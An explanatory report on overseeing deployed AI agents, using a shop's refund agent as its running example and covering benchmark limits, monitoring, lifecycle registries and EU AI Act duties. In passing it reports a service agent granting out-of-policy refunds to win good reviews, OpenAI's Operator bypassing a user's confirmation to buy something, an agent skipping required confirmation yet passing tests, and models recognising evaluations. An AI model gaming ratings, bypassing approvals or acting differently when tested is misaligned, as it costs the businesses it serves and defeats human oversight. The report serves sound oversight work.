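# Governing AI agents after release: evaluation in use, human-agent collaboration and lifecycle management

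## Why testing before release is not enough for agents

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, changing records or sending messages. A language model at its centre picks an action, a program carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which then picks the next action. Developers now commonly test such systems before release. In the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) call these tests valuable but inherently limited, because most of them take place in controlled settings that leave out the variety of real use.

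Three workflows are meant to cover what the tests miss. Organisations can evaluate agents where the agents work, divide the work and its checking between people and agents, and manage each agent from registration to retirement. The case for trying these workflows is fairly easy to make, but whether they work is much less settled.

### A refund agent on test

An online shop's customer-service agent may be able to look up orders, accept returns and issue refunds. Even a chatbot with no tools can cost its owner money. Air Canada's chatbot told a bereaved passenger that he could buy a ticket first and claim a special fare afterwards, when the airline's rules required him to ask before paying. He won 812.02 Canadian dollars, as Vedomosti's *Искусственная помощь* (2026) recounts, and PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes courts, regulators and insurers making businesses pay for policies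 that their chatbots invent. The Air Canada passenger had to bring a claim to get his money, whereas an agent with a refund tool would have sent it to him directly.

Pre-release testing means evaluating a model or agent before anyone puts it to real use. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a test for this kind of agent that other researchers have widely adopted. Its retail half simulates a shop with 500 customers, 50 products, 1,000 orders, a written policy, and 15 tools, seven of which change the database. A second language model plays the customer. In one of the 115 retail tasks, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. If only the return or only the exchange is possible, the customer prefers whichever saves more money. The agent passes if the database ends up in the single correct state and its messages contain the sums the customer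 asked for.

An agent can pass a test before release and still have a fault. The shop's policy requires the agent to get the customer's confirmation before processing a return, but an agent that skips this step leaves the database in the same state and still gets full marks, as Yao and colleagues themselves point out.

### Why the score may not hold

Language models can give different outputs for the same input, so one successful run does not guarantee the next. Yao and colleagues proposed a measure for this, pass^k, the chance that all of k attempts at a task succeed. If an agent succeeds in c of n trials, the estimate for that task is C(c,k)/C(n,k), the share of possible groups of k trials that contain no failure, and the score is the average over tasks. Current models still lose ground on it. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that work on simulated business records, Gemini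 3.8 Flash passed 480 of 555 tasks in each of two rounds, yet 30 tasks changed outcome between them. Its average success over three rounds was 85.53%, but only 78.20% of tasks succeeded every time. (Had each task carried the same independent chance of success, the second figure would have been about 63%, so the failures do cluster on certain tasks.)

By contrast, *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) reports only limited variation when three models each handled 100 complaint scenarios five times. That result concerns overall scores, however, and the CRM figures show that an overall score can hold steady while individual cases switch between success and failure, which matters to the customers whose refunds go wrong.

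Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 five times on each task. They score consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. If the refund agent grants a valid refund in three of five identical conversations, p is 0.6 and the score is 0.04, barely above the 0 for a coin toss. An agent that wrongly refuses all five times scores a perfect 1, so consistency has to be measured alongside accuracy. Across these releases, accuracy rose much faster than their combined measure of reliability. On the customer-service tasks, the newest models broke rules far less often than older ones, but wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

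Real customers also differ from simulated ones. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people played the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks while the agent stayed the same. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators, which tended to be polite, give all the details at once and push back less when something went wrong. The automatic score also often disagreed with people's own judgments. They judged a third of the "passes" to be failures or only partial successes, and 70.6% of the "fails" to be successes. The participants were paid to play a role, so their situation still differed from that of customers who want their own money back.

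The gap between an agent's performance with simulated users and with real ones varies in size and direction, depending on the task and the user. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated customers made a retail agent look better than it was on moderately difficult tasks and worse than it was on the hardest. The agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks when the customer spoke Standard American English and 39.4% when the customer spoke African American Vernacular English. It ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so the success rates are out of date, but a test that uses only one kind of simulated customer cannot reveal such differences between customers in any model.

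Customers also change after release. A British shop owner claimed on Reddit that a customer had talked his AI assistant into giving 80% off an order of more than £8,000, Hindustan Times reported in *Internet mocks business owner for using AI after chatbot gives 80% discount*. According to Vedomosti, the assistant had run well for six months before that. Nobody has verified the account, but a test with only cooperative shoppers could easily have missed this weakness.

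The systems around the agent change too. Engineers migrate databases, alter the format of the data that a tool returns, or replace the tool. When Rabanser and colleagues renamed fields and changed date formats, most models kept nearly all their accuracy. Rewording the instructions hurt some models more. They tested only a small sample of the changes an organisation might make in a year, and they recommend repeating tests over time to catch drift, meaning a change in an agent's behaviour or results as the model, data, tools or users change.

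Agents' tasks also often take many steps. To issue a refund, an agent has to identify the customer, find the order, read the policy, work out the sum and send it, often with several tool calls for each step. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives the simplest model of how the chance of success falls as steps are added. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and nobody corrects mistakes, then all t steps succeed with probability p^t. At 99% per step, an agent gets twenty steps right 82% of the time. The task length at which the success rate falls to s is about ln(s)/ln(p), so an agent with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and one with 99.9% has an even chance of completing 693. A short test is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent will succeed or fail at a long task.

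Real agents break both assumptions. Sinha and colleagues found that models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones, although "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, largely did not. Agents can also correct themselves, but *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that long tasks fail mainly because a single early mistake is rarely caught or reversed, not because agents make mistakes more often on them. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how a wrong ID or a missing filter stays in the agent's working material, where later steps treat it as correct. A refund agent that opens the wrong order can follow the returns policy correctly from then on and still pay out the wrong sum. A check in the middle of a task therefore has some value that a better average score would not provide.

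The last reason is that some models can tell when they are being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The models had AUROC scores between 0.76 and 0.89. AUROC is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, and guessing gives 0.5. Within each closed-source family, the newest model did best. The benchmark measures whether models can recognise a test when asked; they mention being tested less often when unprompted. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.7, in which the model voiced awareness of being tested in roughly 9% of transcripts from one evaluation.

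It is unclear whether this awareness changes what models do. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites one study which found that voiced awareness had little causal effect on the results of open-weight reasoning models, and another which found that it made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the result is no longer a guide to its behaviour in use. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, raises this concern. It adds that some dangerous scenarios are recognisable as tests because nobody yet uses models for such tasks. Handling returns is an ordinary job for a model, so this is probably the weakest reason to doubt the refund agent's test results.

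### What the shop can do after release

Downstream evaluation means measuring what an agent does in real use and what happens as a result. The shop might sample real conversations each week, check the refunds against its policy and find out whether the customers had to write in again. Post-deployment monitoring is downstream evaluation that is repeated or continuous. Rao and colleagues define it broadly as any type of measurement once a system is in at least partial operation, so a daily count of refunds and their average size would qualify.

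Such a count could matter. Todd's *AI Failures Happen When No One is Looking* relays a CNBC report of a case IBM described, in which a customer-service agent granted a refund outside company policy, received a good review for it, and kept granting such refunds to get more good reviews. The account is second-hand and gives little detail, but each of those conversations would have ended with a happy customer, so the fault would have shown up only in the totals.

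To find out why an agent went wrong, the shop also needs a trace, the stored record of the agent's steps, tool calls and results. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng et al., 2026) describes how users of Anthropic's Claude Research complained that it missed easily available information. The developers could not tell whether the cause was bad queries, bad choice of sources or failing tools until they added tracing to the live system.

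Human-agent collaboration is the way people and agents divide a task, including who acts, who checks and who can stop the work. At the shop, the agent could prepare each refund and send an employee a permission prompt, which is a request to approve one action before the agent takes it. A mistake the employee spots at this point does almost no harm, but every refund takes up someone's attention, and approval fatigue may set in as the prompts pile up. Alternatively, the agent could send refunds itself while the employee supervises and can interrupt, which helps only if the employee notices trouble in time to stop it. Or the employee could review finished work the next morning, but by then the money has gone, and the review is useful mainly for correcting the accounts and preventing a repeat.

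How good the agent has to be depends on this choice. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish settings where a person reviews output before it takes effect from settings where nobody does. In their view, a 90% success rate may be acceptable for an assistant but unacceptable for an agent that acts alone if nobody can predict which tasks it will fail. The shop could also combine the two arrangements by letting the agent settle small refunds and hand decisions on large ones to a person.

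Lifecycle management is control of an agent from registration through approval, updates and suspension to retirement. It gives the refund agent a named owner, a recorded list of tools and a spending limit. It can include a release gate, which requires stated evidence before a new version or wider permission goes live, so that nobody swaps in a newer model based on the old model's results. When the shop retires the agent, someone has to withdraw its access to the payment system, or it may still be able to send money.

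Rao and colleagues trace much of this to DevOps, an approach to ordinary software that joins development with operation and builds automated tests and monitoring into the whole process. The field was settling on DevOps by 2008, and MLOps later extended automated monitoring to machine-learning systems. Firms now offer "AgentOps" for agents, but Rao and colleagues caution that the inherited tools cover only a small part of what advanced AI systems need. Even routine updates are awkward with agents. Claude Research's agents could be halfway through a job when new software arrived, so its developers ran the old and new versions side by side and gradually moved traffic to the new one, as Ge and colleagues describe.

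### What "effective" could mean

A shop that adopts these workflows might hope to catch more errors, usually measured by the catch rate, the share of harmful or wrong actions that a reviewer or automatic check stops. It might instead want to reduce harm, such as money lost or customers wrongly turned away, or the number of days between the first bad refund and somebody noticing it. It might also want better work overall, with more requests properly resolved. The workload has to be manageable too. Approving 1,000 refunds a day at two minutes each takes about 33 hours of staff time.

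These outcomes can conflict. A check that blocks every refund catches all the wrong ones but makes the agent pointless. A reviewer who stops nine wrong refunds of £5 and misses one of £2,000 has caught 90% of the errors but only about 2% of the money. Fast detection prevents little if the person who sees the alarm has no authority to suspend the agent. A claim that oversight "works" is therefore hard to interpret unless the outcome is specified.

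A workflow may also not work as intended. An approval button lets somebody refuse a payment, but that person might approve requests without reading them. The agent can also skip the approval step. Rabanser and colleagues list an incident in which OpenAI's Operator, an agent that acts through a web browser, bypassed the user's confirmation and made an unauthorised purchase. Ge and colleagues reviewed 355 papers on building and maintaining agents and found that controlled evaluations were common but evidence from sustained operation was more limited. Rao and colleagues call validated methods for monitoring "nascent".

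It is hard to infer how well controls work from the fact that an organisation has them. ITPro's *AI agents aren’t cutting it in customer service* reports a survey in which 74% of more than 2,500 industry leaders said they had shut down or rolled back an agent over governance failures. Among organisations that described their guardrails as fully mature, the figure was 81%. Sinch, the communications company that commissioned the survey, takes this to mean that mature organisations see failures sooner. That may be right, but the figure could also be higher because those organisations ran more agents or riskier ones, or because their guardrails did little to prevent failures. To tell which explanation is right, one would need to know how often the agents failed, including the failures that nobody caught.

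## The proposed workflows and the legal duties behind them

An organisation that wants to know how often its agent fails has to look at ordinary cases as well as those that led to complaints. Downstream evaluation covers both in a repeating cycle. The organisation records what the agent does, scores a sample, collects reports from users and staff, looks for causes, changes the system and tests it again. In lifecycle management, it uses the results to decide what the agent may go on doing. From December 2027, European law will require parts of both processes for some systems.

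### The evaluation loop

The loop starts with traces. For the shop's refund agent, a useful trace holds the customer's messages, every tool call and its result, and the versions of the model and the returns policy in force at the time. *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (Prakash, Lind and Sisodia, 2026) proposes that hospitals track the share of tool calls whose logs show whether the rules allowed the call and which version of the rules applied. With the same record, the shop could separate refunds that broke the policy from refunds that followed a bad policy.

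The shop then has to score a sample of conversations. Ordinary code can check whether a refund exceeded the purchase price, or whether the agent processed a return before the customer confirmed it, which is the fault that τ-bench's marking misses. A second language model can cheaply grade matters of judgement, such as whether the agent explained a refusal clearly. Researchers call this method LLM-as-a-judge. Staff need to grade some of the same conversations because the judge can be wrong too. Picking out large refunds and angry customers finds more faults per hour of work, but at least part of the sample should be random so that the shop can estimate how common faults are.

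Live work is harder to score than a test because nobody has written down the right answers. Practitioners told Rao and colleagues that they lacked this reference data, and a paper by Dolin and colleagues in the same review describes correct labels for live cases as often late, costly or unavailable. For example, a claim that a lamp arrived broken may look valid at first but turn out to be false when the parcel is returned.

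Complaints, reopened cases and staff corrections also provide evidence of how the agent is performing, though they can mislead. One workshop participant warned that people ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when they are unhappy. In the case IBM described, ratings were instead biased upwards, because customers gave good reviews for refunds they should not have received. The shop can use feedback to find conversations worth reading, but would be unwise to treat an average rating as a measure of correct refunds. Incident reports can reveal rare, serious failures that a weekly sample would probably miss.

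A wrong refund can have many causes, such as an ambiguous policy, an old record from the order system, a new model that reads the same instruction differently, or a customer who manipulated the agent. Developers can look for the cause by rerunning the case and changing one of these things at a time, repeating each run because the agent's behaviour varies even when nothing has changed. Once they have fixed the cause, they should rerun the older tests along with the failed case, since rewording an instruction can fix one fault but create another. They then add the failed case to the pre-release tests for the next version and check a fresh sample of live conversations to see whether the fault has become rarer.

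None of this helps unless a bad result leads to a decision. Participants in the NIST workshops wanted "deviation thresholds", limits that an organisation sets in advance to trigger a review or a correction. One of them asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" The shop might decide that if more than 1% of sampled refunds break the policy, the agent can no longer send money and goes back to drafting refunds for an employee to approve.

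### What practitioners say is missing

Refund errors are only one thing a shop could monitor. Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories, which overlap somewhat.

| Category | Question | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Share of refunds that match the policy |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Failed calls to the payment system |
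| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people and of high quality? | Whether customers understand a refusal |
| Security | Is the system secure against attacks and misuse? | Attempts to talk the agent into a discount |
| Compliance | Does the system follow laws and directives? | Whether refusals respect consumer law |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Whether wrong refusals fall mostly on one group |

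Rao and colleagues developed these six categories from 87 papers and three online workshops in April and May 2025. By the report's count, the workshops drew 33 federal staff, 26 outside experts and 157 participants from a NIST-run consortium. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements into the categories and into lists of gaps, barriers and open questions, and the team sorted excerpts from the papers in the same way. The result is a good guide to what practitioners find difficult. But they did not test any monitoring method, and the number of people who mention a problem is a poor measure of how much harm it does. They also stopped collecting papers in June 2025, so the report leaves out more than a year of work on agents.

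The workshop participants talked about human factors proportionally more than the papers did, while the papers paid more attention to security. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have underexplored how people interact with deployed systems. (It may also just reflect who came to the workshops.)

Many participants complained about a lack of trusted standards. They often did not know what to measure, what counted as normal performance, or how large a change should worry them. Standards are hard to write because the right measures depend on the job, so a measure like the number of refunds is no use to a hospital.

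Organisations also struggle to get the information they need. A refund may pass through the shop's website, a model company's servers and a payment processor, each with its own logs, and the industry has no agreed way of labelling which agent did what. The model company may not know how the shop uses its model, and the shop cannot examine the model's internal workings. Sharing more of these logs would help, but they contain customers' personal data, and even timestamps can help identify someone. Companies also have little incentive to report incidents to others. Staff may use AI services through personal accounts, which leaves the employer with no records.

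Some basic questions remain open. Participants asked who should do the monitoring, how often an organisation should re-evaluate a system and, in one case, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" An organisation would have to settle these questions before it could run the evaluation loop.

### Measuring effects on people and organisations

An agent can score well on benchmarks, which are standard tests on fixed data, while the work around it gets worse. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025), a position paper, distinguishes three orders of effect. First-order effects, the only ones benchmarks measure, are the system's immediate outputs, such as a correct or incorrect refund. Second-order effects are the longer-term results of using the system. For example, employees who approve hundreds of drafted refunds might forget the returns policy. Third-order effects are broader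 changes in society, such as changes in what customer-service jobs involve.

To study the rest, they propose field tests in which hundreds or thousands of people use a system over days or weeks. Evaluators would randomly assign participants to conditions, record how they use the outputs, and label the conversations for the behaviour of interest. Red teams, testers who try to make the system fail, would look for weaknesses, and the field tests would show whether those weaknesses appear in regular use.

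*CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2027), a paper from a 2026 conference, turns this into a six-stage procedure: contextualise, identify, represent, compare, learn and extend. Each stage produces a document that the next one uses. Its example is a classroom chatbot. School leaders and teachers say they worry that people will defer to it, and the evaluators name this concern "over-reliance". They then look for behaviour that would reveal it, such as how often a teacher reviews AI-generated quizzes for the required learning outcomes. Teachers from different schools try the system, while automated tests run through the same scenarios. The evaluators compare the results, discuss them with the school and set up monitoring of pupils, classrooms, schools and the district. They may also recruit people who do not use AI and give their answers extra weight, because a system can affect people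 who never use it.

Turning a worry into a measure is the most useful step in the procedure and the easiest to get wrong. The shop could measure over-reliance by how often employees change or reject the agent's drafts. If they change or reject only 1%, the drafts may be excellent, or the employees may have stopped reading them. The shop can't tell which without knowing how many drafts were wrong.

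A single shop is unlikely to recruit hundreds of test subjects. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, describe a shared facility called FRAME, at Virginia State University, that would do this for many organisations. Panels of remote participants would carry out realistic tasks with commercial AI systems and report how they used, reworked or abandoned the outputs. Scripts would run the same tasks without people, so that evaluators could compare ideal conditions with actual use. FRAME would publish six families of indicators:

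- how much people use a system
- how they fit it into their tasks
- how well it works for different groups
- signs of risk and harm
- value to the organisation
- effects on culture and society

Schwartz and Waters give the example of an employer who might expect generative AI to save time because of its capability scores, although a workplace field study found that staff handled more tasks at once, took on a wider range of work and worked more intensely. Schwartz and Waters call the scores "abstract" knowledge and the workplace findings "contextual" knowledge. FRAME is meant to add "systematic" knowledge by making such findings comparable across many sites.

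These are still plans, and none of the three papers reports a trial. Because Reva Schwartz is the first author of all three, their agreement is not independent support. FRAME is also not downstream evaluation in the strict sense, because it would recreate organisations' workflows with stand-in tasks instead of using their internal data. This protects privacy, but the participants would be like the people Zhou and colleagues paid to play τ-bench customers, who had no refund of their own at stake. Schwartz and Waters have so far described the formulas for their indicators only at a high level, so nobody outside the project can yet check whether the indicators measure what they are supposed to.

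### A registry that controls releases

Kang and Wang (2026), in *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle*, propose tying an agent's status to its evaluation results, to keep those results from sitting unread in a report. Many organisations add an agent to their registry, or catalogue, after deciding to deploy it. Kang and Wang want developers to register the agent before that decision. Software then lets it advance only if its test results are good enough.

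They describe the lifecycle as a state machine, in which an agent is always in one of five states and can move between them only under set rules. A draft agent is still in development, an approved one can go into limited trials, and a published one serves real users. A deprecated agent is being phased out, and a retired one no longer runs, though the registry keeps its evaluation history. An agent in state s with evidence e can move to state s′ only if the evidence meets the requirements for s′, which they write as δ(s, e) = s′ only if gate(s′, e) is true.

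| Move | Evidence | What sets it off |
|---|---|---|
| Draft to approved | Correctness and tool accuracy of at least 0.90, faithfulness to source data of at least 0.80, helpfulness of at least 0.70, responses within 15 seconds, harmful outputs below 5% | Developer submits the agent |
| Approved to published | Passes over several evaluation cycles, plus a person's sign-off | Approval process |
| Published to deprecated | Scores below a threshold, a newer version that passes, or an evaluation that is too old | Automatic alarm |
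| Deprecated to published | Fresh evaluation that passes every gate | Re-evaluation and new approval |
| Deprecated to retired | Grace period over, users moved elsewhere, no traffic left | Scheduled clean-up |
| Published to draft | Critical failure, such as harmful output or a data breach | Emergency rollback |

To deal with drift, the software flags an agent as stale and tests it again if more than a set number of days have passed since its last evaluation. The agent keeps its status if it passes and becomes deprecated if it fails. A new version starts as a separate draft and replaces the old one only if it passes every gate and has a higher overall quality score. That score is a weighted average, with 25% of the weight on completing the task and 10% on coping with longer conversations.

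Kang and Wang tried this with six human-resources agents, built from three models, each deployed in two ways. The agents looked up employees, checked compliance rules and calculated pay, all with made-up data. In the first evaluation, each agent answered five prompts. The four agents that ran on Anthropic's Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 moved to published status. The two that ran on Amazon's Nova Pro stayed at approved status because the model scored 0.22 for helpfulness in longer conversations and the gate required 0.70.

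Nova Pro had passed the single-question tests, and its overall quality score was 0.859, not far behind Sonnet's 0.931. Longer conversations make up a tenth of the overall score, so even a zero on them would lower it by only 0.1 points. A shop that chose its refund agent on the overall score alone could easily miss a weakness that would affect any customer with a follow-up question.

The gates were less strict than they look. One Nova Pro agent scored 0.80 for correctness in the first round, below the required 0.90, and Kang and Wang still marked it as a pass. Five prompts are also too few to enforce that threshold. If each answer is either right or wrong, an agent that is right 80% of the time will get all five right about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The limit on harmful outputs has the same problem, because the lowest nonzero rate measurable with five prompts is 20%. A rate just under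 5% would still mean nearly 50 harmful conversations a day at a shop that handles 1,000.

Kang and Wang tested the later stages of the lifecycle much less. They backdated timestamps to check that the software flagged stale agents. They simulated a demotion using Nova Pro, which had never been published, and they did not retire any agent. They describe the work as architectural validation and do not claim statistical significance. The trial shows that software can register agents, hold some back and promote others. It had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether organisations that use such a registry have fewer failures.

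The design also has no state for suspension. An agent can go straight back to draft after a critical failure, but a published agent whose scores merely fall becomes deprecated and, in the simulated case, retires after a 30-day grace period. A month is far too long for an agent that has started paying the wrong amounts. The shop would have to class wrong payments as critical failures, or add a suspended state in which the agent cannot act while somebody investigates.

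It is also unclear whether other agents can still find a deprecated agent in the meantime. Under Kang and Wang's definitions, it stays visible in the registry with a warning, but they report that searches in their trial left it out. This makes little difference for the refund agent, because customers reach it through the shop's website and could still talk to it if the registry hid it.

### Expiry dates and written permission

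Prakash and colleagues pay more attention to switching agents off. Their framework for hospitals has five layers. The first is a registry that records each agent's identity and owner. The second, a coordination layer, settles conflicts between agents, so that one planning a patient's discharge cannot override one handling medication safety. The third limits the patient data that agents can access and keep in memory. The fourth checks actions against policy as they happen and includes a kill switch. The fifth manages changes and retirement. Every agent has an expiry date, and retiring an agent automatically withdraws its credentials while preserving its decision logs.

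A hospital agent with an expiry date stops unless someone renews it, whereas a published agent in Kang and Wang's registry keeps running as long as it passes its tests, even if nobody needs it any more. An expiry date is safer when an agent's owner has left the organisation, but the hospital would need good reminders to avoid losing an agent that its staff rely on. The framework also grades hospitals on how quickly they withdraw credentials after an agent is retired or changes role. At the lowest of its four maturity levels this takes more than 30 days, and at the highest it takes at most 48 hours.

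The evidence for the framework comes entirely from a simulation. Prakash and colleagues invented three hospitals with 150, 400 and 800 beds and simulated six months under four conditions: no governance, a registry alone, a general risk-management framework, and their own full framework. They ran each combination of hospital and condition 1,000 times. Their framework reduced incidents by 56–63% compared with no governance. In the 400-bed hospital, withdrawing credentials took 3.1 days under their framework and 15.5 days under the general one.

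These figures follow largely from the assumptions. Prakash and colleagues assumed that their framework could detect 78–92% of problems and the general one 25–50%, so it is unsurprising that theirs did better. Statistical significance does not strengthen the result, since anyone can obtain it by running a simulation more times. They acknowledge that the results are projections and that no field data exist. The simulation is more useful for showing what the benefits depend on. When simulated adoption stalled partway, incidents rose from 0.111 to 0.186 per agent per month, which suggests that a half-finished rollout could lose much of the gain, if the other assumptions are roughly right.

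Even when an agent tests well, an organisation still has to decide what it should be allowed to do. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook written with the consultancy Capgemini, proposes recording that decision in an Agent Capability and Authorization Profile, a written permission for one agent system in one workflow. The profile lists the agent's scope and setting, its authority, the controls on it, the evidence required, the people accountable, and how often they must renew the permission. The organisation works through three phases (design and assessment, preparation and deployment, monitoring and improvement) and has to meet set requirements before moving from one to the next.

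The playbook distinguishes an agent's autonomy, which is how far it decides for itself how to pursue a goal, from its authority, which is what it has permission to do. The refund agent might have a lot of autonomy in investigating a claim but authority to pay out no more than £50. Each deployment also needs named people to define the agent's role, grant it authority, accept the risk, supervise actions with serious consequences and approve major changes. Subject experts decide what acceptable work looks like, and supervisors step in when the agent reaches a limit, for example when it has to escalate a large refund.

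A permission of this kind would work well alongside a registry. The shop's refund agent could pass every correctness test and still have access to payroll data it does not need, which Kang and Wang's quality gates would not detect. The World Economic Forum also points out that many of an organisation's agents may run on the same model, so one weakness could affect all of them at once. That is a reason to keep a searchable record of the model behind each agent. The playbook collects practitioners' advice from working groups, workshops and interviews, and does not compare organisations that followed the advice with others that did not.

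### What the EU AI Act will require

The European Union's AI Act turns some of this advice into law for "high-risk" systems. These include systems used for hiring, credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients, and AI in certain regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that ranks job applicants would probably count as high-risk, but a refund agent probably would not.

Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own name, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, its autonomy and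 its setting. The article does not generally require a person to approve each action, though it requires two people to confirm a match in most uses of remote biometric identification. An employer could therefore choose between permission prompts and live supervision, provided that the oversight is effective. The article does not set a catch rate or any other numerical standard for effectiveness.

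Article 26 applies to deployers, the organisations that use the systems. They must follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system operates and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. An organisation with Kang and Wang's registry would therefore need a way to suspend an agent quickly for reasons other than a test score.

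Under Article 72, providers must follow a documented plan to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime. Where relevant, the analysis must cover how a system interacts with other AI systems, which could matter a good deal for agents that call on one another. Providers decide in their plans what to measure, but much of the data will have to come from deployers. The problems that practitioners described to NIST, such as scattered logs and missing standards, will therefore become legal compliance problems too.

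None of these duties applies yet. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties for uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring, moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It will be some time before anyone can study whether the duties reduce harm.

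*Regulating AI Agents* criticises the Act, with some justification, for relying on reporting before market entry. Providers have to prepare technical documentation and show that a system conforms to the rules before they sell it, but an agent can gain new tools, a new model or new kinds of user afterwards. Prakash and colleagues similarly consider the Act poorly suited to the fast-changing behaviour of systems with several agents. Articles 26 and 72 do cover monitoring in use, but the Act is much vaguer about what that monitoring should measure. A provider could probably formally comply with Article 72 while measuring things that reveal little about the harm its agents do.

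### The cost of checking

The practical objection to all these proposals is that they cost too much. Participants in the NIST workshops mentioned the expense of comprehensive monitoring, of evaluating long agent tasks and of keeping people in the loop. Some organisations may choose not to monitor at all. Rao and colleagues cite a warning by Baker and colleagues that developers may face a "monitorability tax", having to accept slightly weaker models or higher running costs to keep agents' behaviour open to inspection. High wages make human oversight expensive, and people have limited time, so they may not keep up with agents that work quickly and in large numbers.

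Kang and Wang reply that evaluation is cheap, at $2.10 per agent per month, compared with $84 for 10,000 interactions with the Sonnet agent. They calculate that above 25,000 interactions a month, evaluation would come to less than 1% of that agent's running cost. The share falls as traffic grows because the number of test prompts stays at 20 a month. The $2.10 covers four rounds of five prompts, with ten automatic scores for each answer at about one cent per score. It excludes human review, although their design requires a person to sign off before publication.

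At the same price, running ten automatic scores on a real conversation would cost about 10.5 cents, more than twelve times the 0.84 cents that Sonnet's answer costs. Scoring all 10,000 conversations would cost $1,050 a month, while scoring a random 1% would cost $10.50. The obvious way to limit the cost of automatic checks is to score a sample and use ordinary code wherever a rule is clear enough.

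Human review costs far more. If an employee spends two minutes on each conversation and costs the shop $30 an hour, reviewing the same 1% would take a little over three hours and cost $100, more than running the agent for the month. Reviewing every conversation would cost $10,000. The cost may also grow faster than the number of agents. Kang and Wang expect evaluation costs to rise in proportion to the number of agents, but in the hospital simulation the overhead of central control grew roughly as that number to the power of 1.3, so doubling the number of agents would multiply the overhead by about 2.5.

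Sharing the work could make the most expensive studies cheaper. Schwartz and colleagues concede in the CIRCLE paper that their approach is slower and needs more resources than automated tests, and that many teams could not sustain it alone. FRAME's standing panels are meant to spread the cost of recruiting and managing participants. They could help with questions many organisations share, such as whether people over-rely on a type of assistant, but not with questions about one organisation's own agent, such as whether a shop's agent sent the wrong refunds last week.

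An organisation can also focus its effort where mistakes would do the most harm. Kang and Wang suggest less frequent evaluation for agents with little traffic, but an agent that handles three large payments a month may deserve more attention than one that answers thousands of questions about opening hours. The World Economic Forum advises organisations to start with tasks where errors are minor and reversible, and to write down the expected benefits beforehand so they can weigh them against the cost of governance. If the $100 of human review led to a fix that prevented one wrong $200 refund each month, it would pay for itself. Whether it would depends on how often the agent makes mistakes and how many the reviewer notices.

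## Calculating what sampling and human review can achieve

The shop may not know its agent's error rate or what share of errors its reviewers will catch, but before it hires anyone it can calculate what would follow from plausible values. This is a good way to rule out plans that cannot work, for example because the sample is too small, but it is much weaker evidence that a plan will work, because somebody still has to check the assumptions.

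### How many conversations to read

Suppose one conversation in 10,000 ends in a serious failure and the shop reads 1,000 at random. If failures are independent, the chance that all 1,000 are fine is 0.9999^1000, or about 90.5%. The shop therefore has only a 9.5% chance of seeing at least one failure. If it handles 1,000 conversations a day, it will have about three such failures a month.

The same reasoning shows how many clean conversations would support a claim that failures are rare. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean conversations in a row is (1 − p)^n. To rule out a rate of p, the shop needs this chance to be at most 5%, so n has to be at least ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p). For a rate of 1%, that comes to 299. "95% confidence" here means that an agent that fails at least 1% of the time would pass the check at most 5% of the time. (It does not mean that an agent that passes has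 a 95% chance of being good enough, which also depends on how good such agents usually are.)

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean conversations needed for 95% confidence | Chance that 1,000 conversations show no failure at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 0.004% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 90.5% |

As a rule of thumb, n conversations without a failure support the claim that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that a target of one failure in a billion requires three billion runs.

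Tests before release have the same limit. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reviews eight public sets of prompts that testers use to provoke harmful outputs. Seven are large enough to rule out a 1% rate of harm, but even the largest, with 2,100 prompts, is too small to rule out 0.1%. A model that produces harmful output once per 1,000 prompts on average would get a perfect score on the 313-prompt StrongREJECT test 73.1% of the time.

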